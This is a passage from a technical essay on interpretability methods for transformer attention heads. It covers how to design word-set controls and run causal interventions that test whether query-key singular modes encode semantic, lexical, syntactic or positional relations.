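If the mode seems to match each instrument to its own profession across many pairs, an earlier layer has probably done the matching. By the middle of the model, other heads may have copied information about the violinist into the vector for "bow". The researcher can check whether the query projection of "bow" rises when "violinist" replaces "bystander" in the same sentence. If it does, the mode may be responding to the result of an earlier comparison.

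Comparison words should also match in frequency. "Visitor" is far more common than "violinist", so a mode that scores rare words higher would seem to respond to the musician. "Bystander" is a closer match. The sentences about rosin and waves use the same word, so its overall frequency is equal, but one sense may still be more common than the other. The full set should therefore include some words that usually refer to an instrument and some that usually don't.

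Subword counts matter because a tokenizer may split "violinist" into more pieces than "fiddler", which changes the distance in tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) avoided this problem by keeping only pairs in which both words are single tokens. It used pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, to score what heads write into the residual stream. It then tested 11 of the relations on source words that span several tokens. In 53 of 64 cases, the scores predicted the heads' outputs about as well as they did for single tokens, or better.

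That result is encouraging, but it concerns what heads write rather than where they attend. A single-token rule would also discard many of the rarer profession names. Alternatively, one can match words by number of tokens and measure the mode at each word's last token. Measuring there fits a finding in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that the heads which copy whole concepts learn during training to attend to the ends of multi-token words.

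### The first layer sees no context

A first-layer head receives each token's vector before information from other tokens has been added to it. "Bow" is the seventh word in both the sentence about rosin and the sentence about waves. If the tokenizer also splits the two sentences into equal numbers of tokens, "bow" has the same vector in both, and so does "violinist". Any first-layer mode must therefore make the same contribution in both sentences. A difference would point to a mistake, such as mismatched token counts.

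In the first layer, the same-form test can find only lexical or positional information. A first-layer mode may still pair "violinist", "fiddler" and "cellist" with "bow", which would show how the model relates words in its vocabulary. But the mode cannot distinguish a violin's bow from a ship's, so it does not encode a relation between the tokens' meanings in context. From the second layer on, the test might also find information about context, because the first layer may have moved information from a word such as "rosin" into the vector of "bow".

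### How much form and meaning matter inside a model

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the effects of form and meaning directly, though on individual neurons and not on query-key modes. They used 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the senses of words. They then compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word and its sense, only the word, only the sense (through a synonym), or neither. From the average similarity of each kind of pair they calculated

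R = (only word shared − only sense shared) / (both shared − neither shared)

If sharing the word adds F to the similarity and sharing the sense adds S, R equals (F − S)/(F + S). It is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if both matter equally and −1 if only the sense matters. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which means the word's share of the combined effect fell from about 87% to 65%. Sharing a word raised similarity more than sharing a sense did in all nine models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

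The numbers probably understate the role of meaning, because two uses of the same word match exactly in form, while synonyms match only roughly in meaning. They also depend on the assumption that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the departure from additivity was below 0.04 in every model, but that limit is almost as large as the gap in the largest model between sharing only a word and sharing only a sense, which was 0.041.

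They also computed R for the starting vectors in the lookup table and got 0.71 for GPT-2. These vectors don't depend on a word's sense, so synonyms are already about 29% of the way from unrelated words to identical ones before the model processes any context. A test that replaces "violinist" with "fiddler" is therefore fairly easy to pass.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect of form does not come only from the lookup table, because R is slightly higher in the first layer's neurons than in the starting vectors. But from GPT-2's second layer on, R is lower than in the starting vectors, so much of the effect could still come from the table. Either way, information about which word a token is remains available throughout the model, so a lexical mode is possible at any depth.

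A mode that treats both kinds of bow alike fails the same-form test. It may be lexical, but it could also be syntactic, positional or active on almost every input, which is why the other sentences are needed. Ait Hou and Hwa describe an SAE feature in GPT-2 that responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, and conclude that it encodes lexical form. But the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs, and a feature that responds so widely would fail to distinguish senses whether or not it tracked any particular word.

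### Estimating the four effects

The sentences in the table mostly change one property at a time. A fuller design combines the changes, so that it can also show whether, for example, the effect of meaning disappears at longer distances. Each pair then needs four versions of the words:

- "violinist" and "bow", with the clue about rosin
- "violinist" and "bow", with the clue about waves
- "fiddler" and "bow", with the clue about rosin
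- "bystander" and "toast"

Writing each version in two grammatical constructions and at two distances gives 16 sentences per pair. Where possible, the third version should replace both words, as "fisherman" and "pole" replace "angler" and "rod".

The researcher can then fit a regression to the mode's contribution c:

c = β_0 + β_S S + β_L L + β_G G + β_D D + error

S is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it does not. L is 1 if the sentence keeps the original words, G is 1 if it keeps the original construction, and D is 1 if it keeps the original distance. Each coefficient estimates how much the contribution changes when one property changes and the others stay the same.

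Suppose that the average contribution is 3.0 with the original words and meaning, 2.4 with the original words in another meaning, 1.2 with other words for the same meaning, and 0.6 with neither. Then the effect of wording, β_L, is 1.8, which is three times the effect of meaning, β_S, at 0.6. A list of top examples would still start with sensible pairs like "violinist" and "bow".

The regression should also include products such as S × L. Suppose a mode contributes 3.0 with the original words and meaning but nothing in the other three versions. The mode needs both conditions at once, but β_S and β_L are each 1.5 on average, which looks like two separate effects. Because the contribution is a product of two projections, it is also worth fitting the same regression to each projection. This can show, for example, that the query side responds to the sense of "bow" while the key side responds only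 to the word "violinist".

Sentences about the same word pair are not independent. Herbert Clark made a related point about psychology in a 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested whether a result was likely to hold for new participants but treated their sample of words as the whole language, so their conclusions applied only to those words.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Suppose we measure the effect of meaning in 1,000 sentences, 50 for each of 20 word pairs. The true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and measurements within a pair vary by the same amount. Treating the 1,000 measurements as independent gives a standard error of 0.045, while the correct value is √(1/20 + 1/1000), or 0.23. An average effect of 0.2 is therefore less than one standard error from zero, but the mistaken analysis would put it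 at more than four.

A mixed-effects regression solves this by giving every pair its own average and effect of meaning, and by estimating how much these vary. The sentence frames need the same treatment if several pairs share them. More sentences about violinists make the estimate for violinists more precise, but only more pairs can show whether the result holds for professions in general. If the effect averages 0.5 and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, a study needs a little over 30 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding that many takes some work because the instrument must have a second meaning, as in the pairs organist and organ, draughtsman and compass, and percussionist and triangle.

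Each pair still needs enough sentences, particularly for classifying individual modes. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its average activation differs between two senses by more than two standard deviations. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons met this standard. With five sentences per sense, the minimum in their data, a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the sense would meet it by chance about 1.3% of the time. With ten sentences, which is close to their average, that rate falls to about 0.03%.

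The researcher should use half of the word pairs to choose the mode and keep the other half for the final test. No word can appear in both halves, even in different sentences. If "violinist" and "bow" are in the first half, "cellist" and "bow" cannot be in the second, because "bow" would be repeated.

The words are usually the only random sample, since the model's weights are fixed. A claim about a type of model would also need several training runs. Rivière and Trott analyzed attention heads during training and repeated the analysis on all the available runs of Pythia-14M, which differ only in their random seed. Repeating a study of modes is harder, because mode 12 in one run has no particular connection with mode 12 in another. Researchers would have to use one set of words to find the corresponding mode in each run and a second set to test it.

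It also helps to test the word set on heads whose behaviour is already known. A head that attends to the previous token should show a large effect of distance, and a head that detects repeated words should show a large effect of wording. For grammar, *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* cites earlier work identifying four GPT-2 heads that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. If a set with verbs as queries shows no effect of grammar for these heads, its grammatical contrast is too weak.

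### Measuring position across a whole corpus

A word set tests only the distances between words that its author chose. In Rivière and Trott's original sentences, the disambiguating word was also the previous token, so they subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token from its attention to the disambiguating word. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads still attended significantly more to the disambiguating word. A researcher could do the same for a mode by subtracting its average contribution at the same distance in general text.

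The split into mean, position and content in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* adapts a method that Song and Zhong developed for language models, so it should apply to text. It divides the query and the key into three parts each, which makes a mode's contribution a sum of nine products. A semantic relation should appear in the product of the two content parts.

The mixed products of content and position carried a larger share of the attention energy in DINOv2, which was trained without labels, than in a model trained on labelled images. Such mixing matters for a semantic claim because a mode can be sensitive to content and still depend on its position. In text, a mode might link "bow" to "violinist" only when "violinist" is near the beginning.

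For text, the method is limited because it measures a token's absolute position, while the positional reading is usually about the distance between two tokens. It also detects only positional information in the residual stream. In a model with rotary embedding, a mode could therefore appear to depend only on content and still depend heavily on distance, so C_kk(Δ) is a better check for such models.

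Even a mode driven entirely by content could be lexical, because content includes which word a token is. The vision paper notes that finer averages are possible, such as one for each semantic class. For text, an average for each word would be useful. Suppose "bow" has an average query projection of 1.5 across all its uses, and 1.7 in the sentence about rosin. Then context adds only 0.2, and the other 1.5 would be expected even in a sentence about a ship.

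### Letters in place of names

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) went further in removing the influence of wording. They used 1,000 paragraphs in which the relations between entities were already labelled, including "used for", "part of" and "hyponym of". They replaced each entity with a capital letter and deleted the most common function words, so a head could not rely on anything the model had learned about the entities' names.

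For each pair of related entities, the researchers looked for heads through which a later token attended to the first entity more than twice as strongly as to any other token. They then measured how much the head's output raised the probability of the second entity, compared with the other earlier tokens. Between 5 and 15 of the 384 heads in InternLM2-1.8B stood out for each relation. Some heads also scored well with the two entities swapped, so a relation can work in both directions within one head.

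Replacing names with letters gives good evidence against a lexical explanation, but position could still explain the result, because related entities tend to be close together and in a typical order. For grammatical relations, Ren and colleagues compared real pairs with pairs whose second member was replaced by the tenth token of the text. The best heads scored close to 0.3 on real subjects and objects and below 0.1 on the substitutes. But the tenth token is often at a different distance and may not be the right kind of word. A stricter control would use two unrelated letters from the same paragraph, at the same distance as a related pair. The letters should also be assigned at random, so that a head that just follows "B" with "C" gains no advantage.

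The study provides little evidence about query-key modes, because its score measures what a head writes after it has attended to the first entity. That attention can come from any later token, even one that has nothing to do with the relation, so keys that favor entities would be enough to produce it.

Removing the original word can also work for modes. A researcher could write "The violinist's name was Mara. Mara rubbed rosin on the *bow*" and use the second "Mara" as the key token. The name is connected with music only through the first sentence. If the mode's contribution is much higher than when the first sentence introduces Mara as a bystander, the mode is using information from context. This would be better evidence than testing any number of synonyms for "violinist".

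Ren and colleagues also found that their semantic heads emerged at about the same time in training as the model's ability to discover patterns in examples, but timing alone cannot show that one causes the other. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* later gave more direct evidence that some heads handle meaning, showing that its concept heads are responsible for translating words. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy literal tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the concept heads seem a good place to look for semantic modes.

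### One task in four languages

Translation changes most word forms, and it can separate senses that share a spelling in English. In French, a violin's bow is an *archet* and a ship's bow is a *proue*. A mode that links professions to instruments should respond to *violoniste* and *archet* if the model represents both languages in the same way.

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to compare the name task across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They wrote 800 prompts, with four wordings and two orders of the names in each language. In both mGPT and Gemma-2 2B, mostly the same heads were active in all four languages.

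The signals passed between these heads were less consistent. Franco and colleagues listed the connections and singular directions the model used for each prompt, then measured what share two prompts had in common. The prompts grouped first by name order and then by language in mGPT, and only by language in Gemma-2 2B. So a head can do the same job in two languages while relying on partly different signals.

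If a head uses one mode for English and another for French, the English mode encodes at least something about English, so describing it as one that "links the recipient to the verb of giving" would be too general. Evidence that a head is shared between languages therefore does not show that any of its modes is shared.

But the comparison may exaggerate the differences between modes, because it counts a signal as different if a different earlier component wrote it, even when the singular direction is the same. The names were also adapted to each language, which could explain some of the differences. The name task depends on repetition and grammatical roles, so we cannot infer from it whether a relation such as profession to instrument would use the same mode in every language.

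Franco and colleagues also found that the models used more similar signals for more closely related languages. In mGPT, the distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their syntactic distance at 0.83 and with their genetic distance (how distantly they are related by descent) at 0.88. The values for Gemma-2 2B were similar. The correlations are based on only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. If they hold up, they fit the idea that some of the signals reflect grammar, which similar languages share.

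Another example comes closer to a relation in meaning. Gemma-2 2B read the English sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card", followed by its French translation without the last word. It predicted *carte* with a probability of 99%, compared with about 8% without the English sentence. ACC++ traced part of this prediction to two heads that attend from the French article *une* to "card". However, the two sentences list the items in the same order, so the heads might attend to "card" because of its place in the list. Changing the English sentence to "a card and a book" would test this. The modes behind this attention could then be tested on the same word sets as any others.

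### Whether text can separate meaning from wording

We can't change the meaning of "bow" in a sentence without changing other words too. To make it refer to part of a ship instead of a violin bow, we had to replace "rubbed rosin" with "watched waves", so a mode that responds to "bow" only after the word "rosin" would pass the test. Synonyms are imperfect too, since "fiddler" suggests folk music more than "violinist" does. And a language model learns about meaning from which words occur together, so one could doubt that there is a semantic property to find, apart from many facts about wording.

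Using many different clues helps separate meaning from wording. "Strings", "varnish", "cello" and "orchestra" can all indicate that a bow is a violin's without mentioning rosin, so a mode that depends on the word "rosin" will fail with most of them. If a mode responds to any good evidence that the bow belongs to a violin, including in sentences the researcher wrote after choosing the mode, a purely lexical description seems to add little.

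The rest of the objection is sound, but it counts against an all-or-nothing use of the word "semantic". A researcher can instead state which changes the mode survives, and by how much. One way to measure this is the share of the contribution that remains after a change, with unrelated words as the zero point:

share retained = (contribution after the change − contribution with unrelated words) / (original contribution − contribution with unrelated words)

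With the averages from the regression example, the mode retains (1.2 − 0.6)/(3.0 − 0.6), or 25%, when the wording changes, and 75% when the meaning changes. Most people would not call this mode semantic, but we can describe what it does without settling the definition. The difference between the two shares, 0.5, is Ait Hou and Hwa's R.

Franco and colleagues' results for English prompts suggest how much such profiles can differ between models. They traced the name task in 15 wordings and two name orders. In GPT-2 Small, the traces split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. So the signals in GPT-2 mostly stay the same when the wording changes but not when the order does, and those in Pythia are more sensitive to wording.

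The regression could also use human ratings of how related two uses of a word are, instead of the yes-or-no variable S. The sentences that Rivière and Trott used come with such ratings, from 1 for totally unrelated to 5 for the same sense. A cellist's bow is very close in meaning to a violinist's, an archer's bow is further away, and a ship's bow is further still. If the mode encodes the relation, its contribution after "violinist" should fall in roughly that order, and the decline should be similar for words the researcher has not used before.

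## Removing or swapping a single mode

Controlled word sets can show that a mode's contribution changes with meaning, but that contribution may not affect what the model does. The head's other modes may outweigh it, or later layers may not use what the head copies. To find out, a researcher has to change the mode while the model runs and observe the result.

Researchers can measure the effect of removing or swapping a mode on the attention score, the attention weight or the model's output. The score is the least informative because the formula for a mode's contribution already gives the change. If a mode adds 1.9 to a score, removing it lowers the score by 1.9, and measuring this only checks the code. The attention weight shows whether the mode matters given everything else competing for the head's attention. The output shows whether the model's predictions depend on the mode. Most studies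 measure the output as a difference between two logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

### Four interventions

The simplest intervention sets σ_k to zero, which removes the mode for every pair of tokens. If key token j had weight w_j and the mode contributed c_j to its score, the new weight is

w'_j = w_j e^(−c_j) / Σ_l w_l e^(−c_l)

Suppose three keys have weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the mode contributes 2, 0.5 and 0 to their scores. Without the mode, the weights are 0.43, 0.37 and 0.20. The second key gains attention even though the mode had been raising its score, and the third key's weight quadruples even though the mode didn't affect its score. Both gain because softmax weights must add up to one. A word that gains attention after the removal may therefore not be one the mode had suppressed. The change in the ratio between two keys' weights is a safer measure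 because it depends only on the mode's contributions to those two keys' scores.

Finding no effect is also ambiguous. If there are only two keys and one scores 8 higher than the other, it receives 99.97% of the attention weight. Removing a mode that contributes 3 of those 8 still leaves the key with 99.3%, so the mode looks irrelevant. Removing a second mode that also contributes 3 reduces the weight to 88%.

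Replacing the query projection a_i with its average ā is more selective than removing the mode. The mode still contributes in proportion to ā b_j, so its key preference remains and only the interaction disappears. In the earlier example, the mode favoured one key over another by 2.5, and key preference accounted for 2.25 of this. Setting σ_k to zero would reduce the gap between the two keys by 2.5, while averaging the query projection would reduce it by only 0.25. A researcher who claims that a mode encodes a relation should report both effects. Averaging the key projections has the same result as removing the mode, because the mode then adds the same amount to every key and the softmax cancels it.

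Subtracting a mode's direction from a token's vector can change more than the head's queries and keys, because the head also copies information from that vector and other components use it too. A cleaner test changes only the input to the query or the key.

With rotary position embedding, the query direction of one mode can also interact with the key directions of the others. In a head with 64 modes, removing u_k from the query input removes up to 64 terms from the score, and removing both u_k and v_k, the latter from the key input, removes up to 127. Removing only the term that pairs u_k with v_k is a much smaller intervention, so a study needs to specify which of these it used.

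The third intervention keeps the mode and removes the other 63. If the head still attends to the same token, the mode is sufficient to pick it out from the other keys in that sentence. But a single mode ranks the keys in the same order for all queries whose projections onto it have the same sign, so success in one sentence is weak evidence about others. Franco and Crovella observed that a few modes with strongly negative contributions help determine when a head does not concentrate on a token. A head without those modes may attend to the right token in the test sentence and to many wrong ones elsewhere.

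Finally, a researcher can swap a projection between two matched tokens. For example, "bow" in "The violinist watched waves from the bow" could receive the query projection it has in "The violinist rubbed rosin on the bow", while its other 63 projections stay the same. If the head's attention to "violinist" rises to its level in the rosin sentence, this one projection accounts for the difference in attention between the two sentences.

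### What an effect leaves open

If removing or swapping a mode changes the model's output, the model uses that mode. The change does not show what the mode encodes, because removing a mode that responds to the word "violinist", to the subject of a verb or to a token five places back could also make the model worse at answering a question about the violinist.

Swaps can narrow this down if the researcher chooses the source of the new value carefully. The table shows what should happen to the head's attention to "violinist" in "The violinist rubbed rosin on the *bow*" when the researcher replaces the query projection of "bow" with one from another sentence. The semantic claim in this example is that the mode links professions and instruments in general.

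| Source of the new projection | Semantic | Lexical | Syntactic or positional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cellist rubbed rosin on the *bow*. | same | same | same |
| The violinist watched waves from the *bow*. | lower | same | same |
| The surgeon wiped blood off the *scalpel*. | same | lower | same |
| The violinist rubbed butter on the *toast*. | lower | lower | same |

The cellist sentence shows how much the result varies when nothing relevant changes. All four sources have similar grammar and the same query position, so testing the syntactic and positional readings requires more sources that vary the grammar and position. The researcher should also repeat the swaps on the key side, with projections from words such as "fiddler" and "bystander".

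The projections already determine how each swap changes the score, so the researcher learns something new only from the changes in the attention weight and the output. The output measure should depend on the relation. For example, the researcher could add "The bow belongs to the" after the rosin sentence and subtract the logit of "captain" from that of "violinist". If swapping in the projection from the ship sentence lowers this difference and swapping in the one from the scalpel sentence does not, the model uses the mode in a way that fits the semantic claim.

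The mode could still depend on a list of instruments that includes "scalpel", or the same head could respond the same way to any object a skilled person holds. Researchers can test such alternatives one at a time by repeating the swap with new word pairs, but they can't tell from the intervention which ones to test.

### Signals removed from the name task

The first causal studies of singular directions in language models used the name task. *Talking Heads*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, mainly decomposed the matrices that determine what heads write. It looked for directions that one head writes in and a later head reads, then changed the signal in those directions. On an artificial task of recalling an item from a list, such changes often improved accuracy by more than 20%. This is good evidence that low-dimensional signals between heads matter. But the study changed directions that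 earlier heads write in, so its results do not show what the later head's query-key modes encode. Franco and Crovella also point out that the study selected one or two singular vectors by hand in each case.

They replaced this manual choice with a rule. For a given pair of tokens, they find the largest set of modes whose contributions add up to zero or less and discard it as noise. The remaining modes, usually 20 or fewer and often just two or three, define a subspace. The rule can discard modes that matter. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1, −1, −1 and −2, it discards even the mode that contributes 3, because the last five contributions add up to zero.

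An earlier head's signal is the part of its output that lies in this subspace. Franco and Crovella either subtracted the signal (ablation) or added it a second time (boosting). They did this either globally, by changing the earlier head's output, which could affect every later component, or locally, by changing only the input to the later head. They measured the logit of the recipient's name minus that of the giver's, using prompts from a set of 256.

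With some exceptions, ablation lowered this difference and boosting raised it, and stronger signals generally had larger effects. After a local intervention, a token vector's cosine similarity with the original was generally above 0.999, and its length typically changed by less than 1%. The effects are therefore unlikely to come from pushing the vectors far outside their normal range.

The control was weaker. For comparison, Franco and Crovella changed an equal number of random modes of the same head, drawn from those their rule had discarded. The rule keeps the modes with the largest positive contributions, so the random modes contributed less by construction. A larger effect from changing the selected modes therefore shows that large contributions matter more than small or negative ones, but not that the selected modes carry a particular kind of information.

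Head 6 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, also behaved unexpectedly. When Franco and Crovella removed its incoming signals locally, its attention scores fell, as expected, but the model's preference for the correct name increased, and it increased more when the scores fell further. Removing the same signals globally reduced the preference. Measuring only attention would therefore have suggested that the signals help with the task, but the output of the local test alone would have suggested that they hinder it.

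Most of these interventions affected several modes at once. Franco and Crovella's 2025 paper on attention-causal communication set the stricter goal of finding a small set of signals whose removal would stop a head from attending to a particular token.

ACC++, which refines that paper's method, has to decide which signals to remove first. It estimates the effect of signal i on the weight of key s:

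IG_i = ∫ p_s(t) [C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)] dt, with t from 0 to 1

C_ij is the signal's contribution to the score of key j, and p_j(t) is the weight of key j when all the scores are multiplied by t. The bracket is the difference between the signal's contribution to the score of key s and its weighted average contribution across all keys. A signal that raises every score equally therefore gets zero, however large it is.

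ACC++ removes signals in this order. For the English name task, Franco and colleagues set the stopping threshold at 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens. With 20 tokens, removal stops once the head gives the key less than 12.5% of its attention. ACC++ estimates each signal's effect only once, before removing anything, so the set it finds is not necessarily the smallest. On the key side, it removes the signal from every available key token, not just the one the head attends to. This matters because competing keys often carry the same signal.

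Falling below the threshold shows only that the signals caused the attention. Franco and colleagues therefore also tested the effect on the model's output. They repeated the 2025 paper's interventions with ACC++ signals in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Ablating or boosting the signals substantially changed performance on the name task, while random signals had much weaker effects. The token vectors again barely changed, with cosine similarities close to 0.99.

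These are the closest experiments so far to removing a single query-key mode, because most ACC++ signals use one singular direction. But a signal is only the part of a mode's input that one component writes. Other components may write along the same direction, so removing the signal may leave much of the mode's contribution in place. The experiments also don't test the automatic descriptions. Removing the signal described as "second element in a parallel pair" could change the output even if the signal actually marks places where "2" or "y" comes next.

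### Query-key masks and output swaps

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) studies singular directions throughout GPT-2 Small and assigns meanings to some of them. It uses three procedures, which support different kinds of claim.

| Procedure | Directions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks | Query-key, output and feed-forward together | Which directions suffice for a task |
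| Readings of single modes | Query-key | Which tokens a mode favours |
| Pronoun swaps | Output | Whether changing what heads write changes the prediction |

A mask multiplies the strength of each singular direction by a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while pushing as many of these numbers as possible towards zero. A mask of zero removes a query-key mode. For output and feed-forward directions, the method replaces whatever the mask removes with activations from an altered prompt. Ahmad and colleagues don't do this for query-key modes because a head has only one softmax, and scores from two prompts would interfere with each other.

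On the name task, about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task that requires the pronoun "he" or "she", about 3% gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. On a third task, which requires a year later than a given one, about 5% gave an exact-match score of only 0.33, although several years can be correct. The masks covered all types of direction at once, so these figures do not show how few query-key modes would be enough. They also do not isolate the effect of any single mode.

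Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much individual modes contribute to scores. In head 6 of layer 9, the seventh mode raised the scores of names and other entities by an average of 3.52 and lowered those of action words such as "went" and "gave" by an average of 4.44, before division by √d_h. They describe this as a semantic separation of entities and actions. But the entities are nouns and the actions are verbs, so a mode that distinguishes parts of speech would give the same results. Testing nouns that name actions, such as "departure", could distinguish the two explanations.

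The same head's 28th mode supposedly detects important entities. It gave "Kevin" 5.22 at first mention but 2.07 at the second, which is lower than the 2.92 to 3.85 it gave "and". The mask for this mode was 0.97, so the model probably uses it for the name task, but that doesn't show that the description is right.

Reading a mode can also suggest a role that the model does not need. In the task with years, one mode of head 1 in layer 9 gave its highest score to the crucial year in 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask was 0.00003. The low mask shows that the model can do the task without this mode when the others remain. The full model may still use it, because other modes of the same head also gave high scores to that token and the mask training penalises redundancy.

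In the paper's strongest causal test, Ahmad and colleagues measured the average activity of certain output directions in prompts that call for "he", such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", and in prompts that call for "she". They then replaced each prompt's values with the averages from the other group and observed whether the prediction changed.

| Strength of the change | "he" changed to "she" | "she" changed to "he" |
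|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Multiplied by 5 | 100% | 100% |

Ahmad and colleagues emphasise that the interventions can reverse predictions completely, but this happens only when they amplify the change. At normal strength, where the values are realistic, the directions account for most predictions of "he" but few of "she". At 20 times that strength, the average logit difference for "he" prompts went from 2.53 in favour of "he" to 42.31 in favour of "she". Such a large change shows that the directions can control the pronoun, which was already likely from the words they promote, but it provides little information about what the model does with ordinary inputs.

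Ahmad and colleagues added the changes to the last token's vector after the final layer, so no later layer processed them and no attention score changed. The swaps are therefore not evidence about query-key modes, though the same design would work for testing them. Ahmad and colleagues list the causal role of individual directions as an open question and suggest patching, which inserts activations from another input, as a next step.

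### Later layers that compensate

When a researcher removes part of a model, other parts often seem to make up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many of these parts do nothing new, because they already oppose the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal also removes their opposition.

They studied four instruction-tuned models that had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Every statement had a partner with the opposite answer and otherwise identical wording. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that together accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then varied the activation of these neurons. If a is the activation on the original statement and a' the activation on its partner, setting the activation to v corresponds to a dose of

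λ = 2(m − v) / (a' − a), where m = (a + a') / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the statement its partner's activation.

This scale shows why setting an activation to zero can be misleading. Suppose the activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which reverses its signal and goes beyond a full swap, but gives the false statement a dose of 2, which strengthens its original signal. The same would happen with a query projection of 3 for the violinist's bow and 1 for the ship's, so swapping the two values is easier to interpret than setting them to zero.

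Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu then measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the correct answer at different doses. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of direction r approximately followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r was reliably different from zero for 68 directions. Of these, 52 had negative slopes and so opposed the signal; the study calls them counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with a median error of about 9% of each direction's range. A component that switches on only after damage would not produce this linear response. The share of counterweights may be different elsewhere, because the study selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

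None of these directions were query-key modes, but the finding affects how to interpret removing one. Suppose a mode causes a head to add 5 to the correct answer's logit, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Removing the mode eliminates both effects, so the logit falls by 3. This drop correctly measures how much the output depends on the mode, but it understates the head's own contribution. If the counterweight subtracted all 5, removing the mode would not change the output, even though the model was using the mode. Measuring the head's attention and its direct effect on the output, in addition to the final output, helps detect such cases.

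Counterweights might also explain the unexpected result for head 6 in layer 9. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found that seven of the ten later heads they could test on the name task followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. But the correct name would gain when head 6 attends to it less only if the counterweights' opposition were stronger than the head's own support, and nobody has shown that it is.

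### Patching through an unused direction

Swaps have a different weakness. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a coordinate can change a model's output even when the model does not normally use that coordinate. For example, a network might turn an input x into three internal numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and output 2h_2 + h_3, which equals x. The output does not depend on h_1, and h_2 could affect it but is always zero, so all the information passes through h_3.

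Swapping the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for another input, x', adds (x' − x)/2 to both h_1 and h_2, so the output becomes x + 2(x' − x)/2 = x'. The swap produces this output by using the information in h_1 to activate h_2, which had been inactive, so it wrongly suggests that this direction carries the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues report similar cases in language models, on the name task and in factual recall.

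Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The arithmetic of the example is correct either way. The dispute is about how often such cases mislead researchers, and whether a direction counts as a wrong explanation just because part of it is normally unread or inactive.

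Query-key modes avoid part of the problem. Each u_k lies entirely in the dimensions that the head reads from query tokens. The directions also come from the model's weights rather than from a search for the largest effect on the output, which could favour directions that activate something unusual. This protection applies to local interventions. If the researcher instead changes the token's vector for the whole model, other components may respond to parts of u_k that are normally inactive for them.

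Even a local swap can add a feature that neither token has if the mode mixes features. For the earlier head that links tools to trades and dishes to restaurants with equal strength σ, one valid decomposition contains a mode with query direction (t + d)/√2, where t is the tool feature and d is the dish feature. If a token with neither feature receives this mode's projection from a tool name, it gains half of t and half of d. Its scores for trades and restaurants then both rise by σ/2, whereas a real tool name would raise the score for trades by σ and leave the score for restaurants unchanged.

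Two checks would catch this. After the swap, the researcher can measure attention to unrelated keys, such as restaurants in this example, and compare it with attention from a real tool name. They can also swap all modes of nearly equal strength together. Swapping both modes in the example would transfer the tool feature and leave the dish feature at zero.

### Controls for a single mode

Researchers should compare the effect of removing a mode with the effect of removing other modes that contribute as much to attention scores. They should match the modes on ordinary text and then compare them on controlled word sets. Matching and comparing them on the same sentence would reveal no difference, because two modes have identical effects on attention when removed if both add the same amount to any given key's score. If removing the mode lowers accuracy on questions about professions and instruments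 by 12 percentage points, while removing matched modes from the same layer lowers it by 3 on average, the size of the contribution alone would not explain the difference.

A second comparison uses unrelated tasks. If removing the mode also lowers accuracy by 12 points on subject–verb agreement and on copying a list of numbers, the mode probably does something more general, such as directing attention to the first token of the text. The tasks should be about equally difficult for the intact model, since an easy task may have enough margin to hide a real effect. Including other questions about music also helps, because removing a mode that tracks the topic would affect those too.

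The strength of an intervention also matters. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of brackets, and trained a probe to read the number of open brackets from the transformer's vectors. Singh then subtracted a fraction α of each vector's component along the probe's main direction, varying α from 0 to 1. As α increased, the share of sequences that the model predicted without error fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

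The damage at each position was more moderate than the fall. If a model is right at 90% of positions and errors are independent, it gets only about 7% of sequences of length 25 completely right. The random control is also easy to beat, because a random direction in the model's 64 dimensions contains, on average, 1.6% of a vector's squared length, and the probe's direction may contain much more. Singh passed the changed vectors only to the final output step, so the experiment doesn't measure how later layers would respond.

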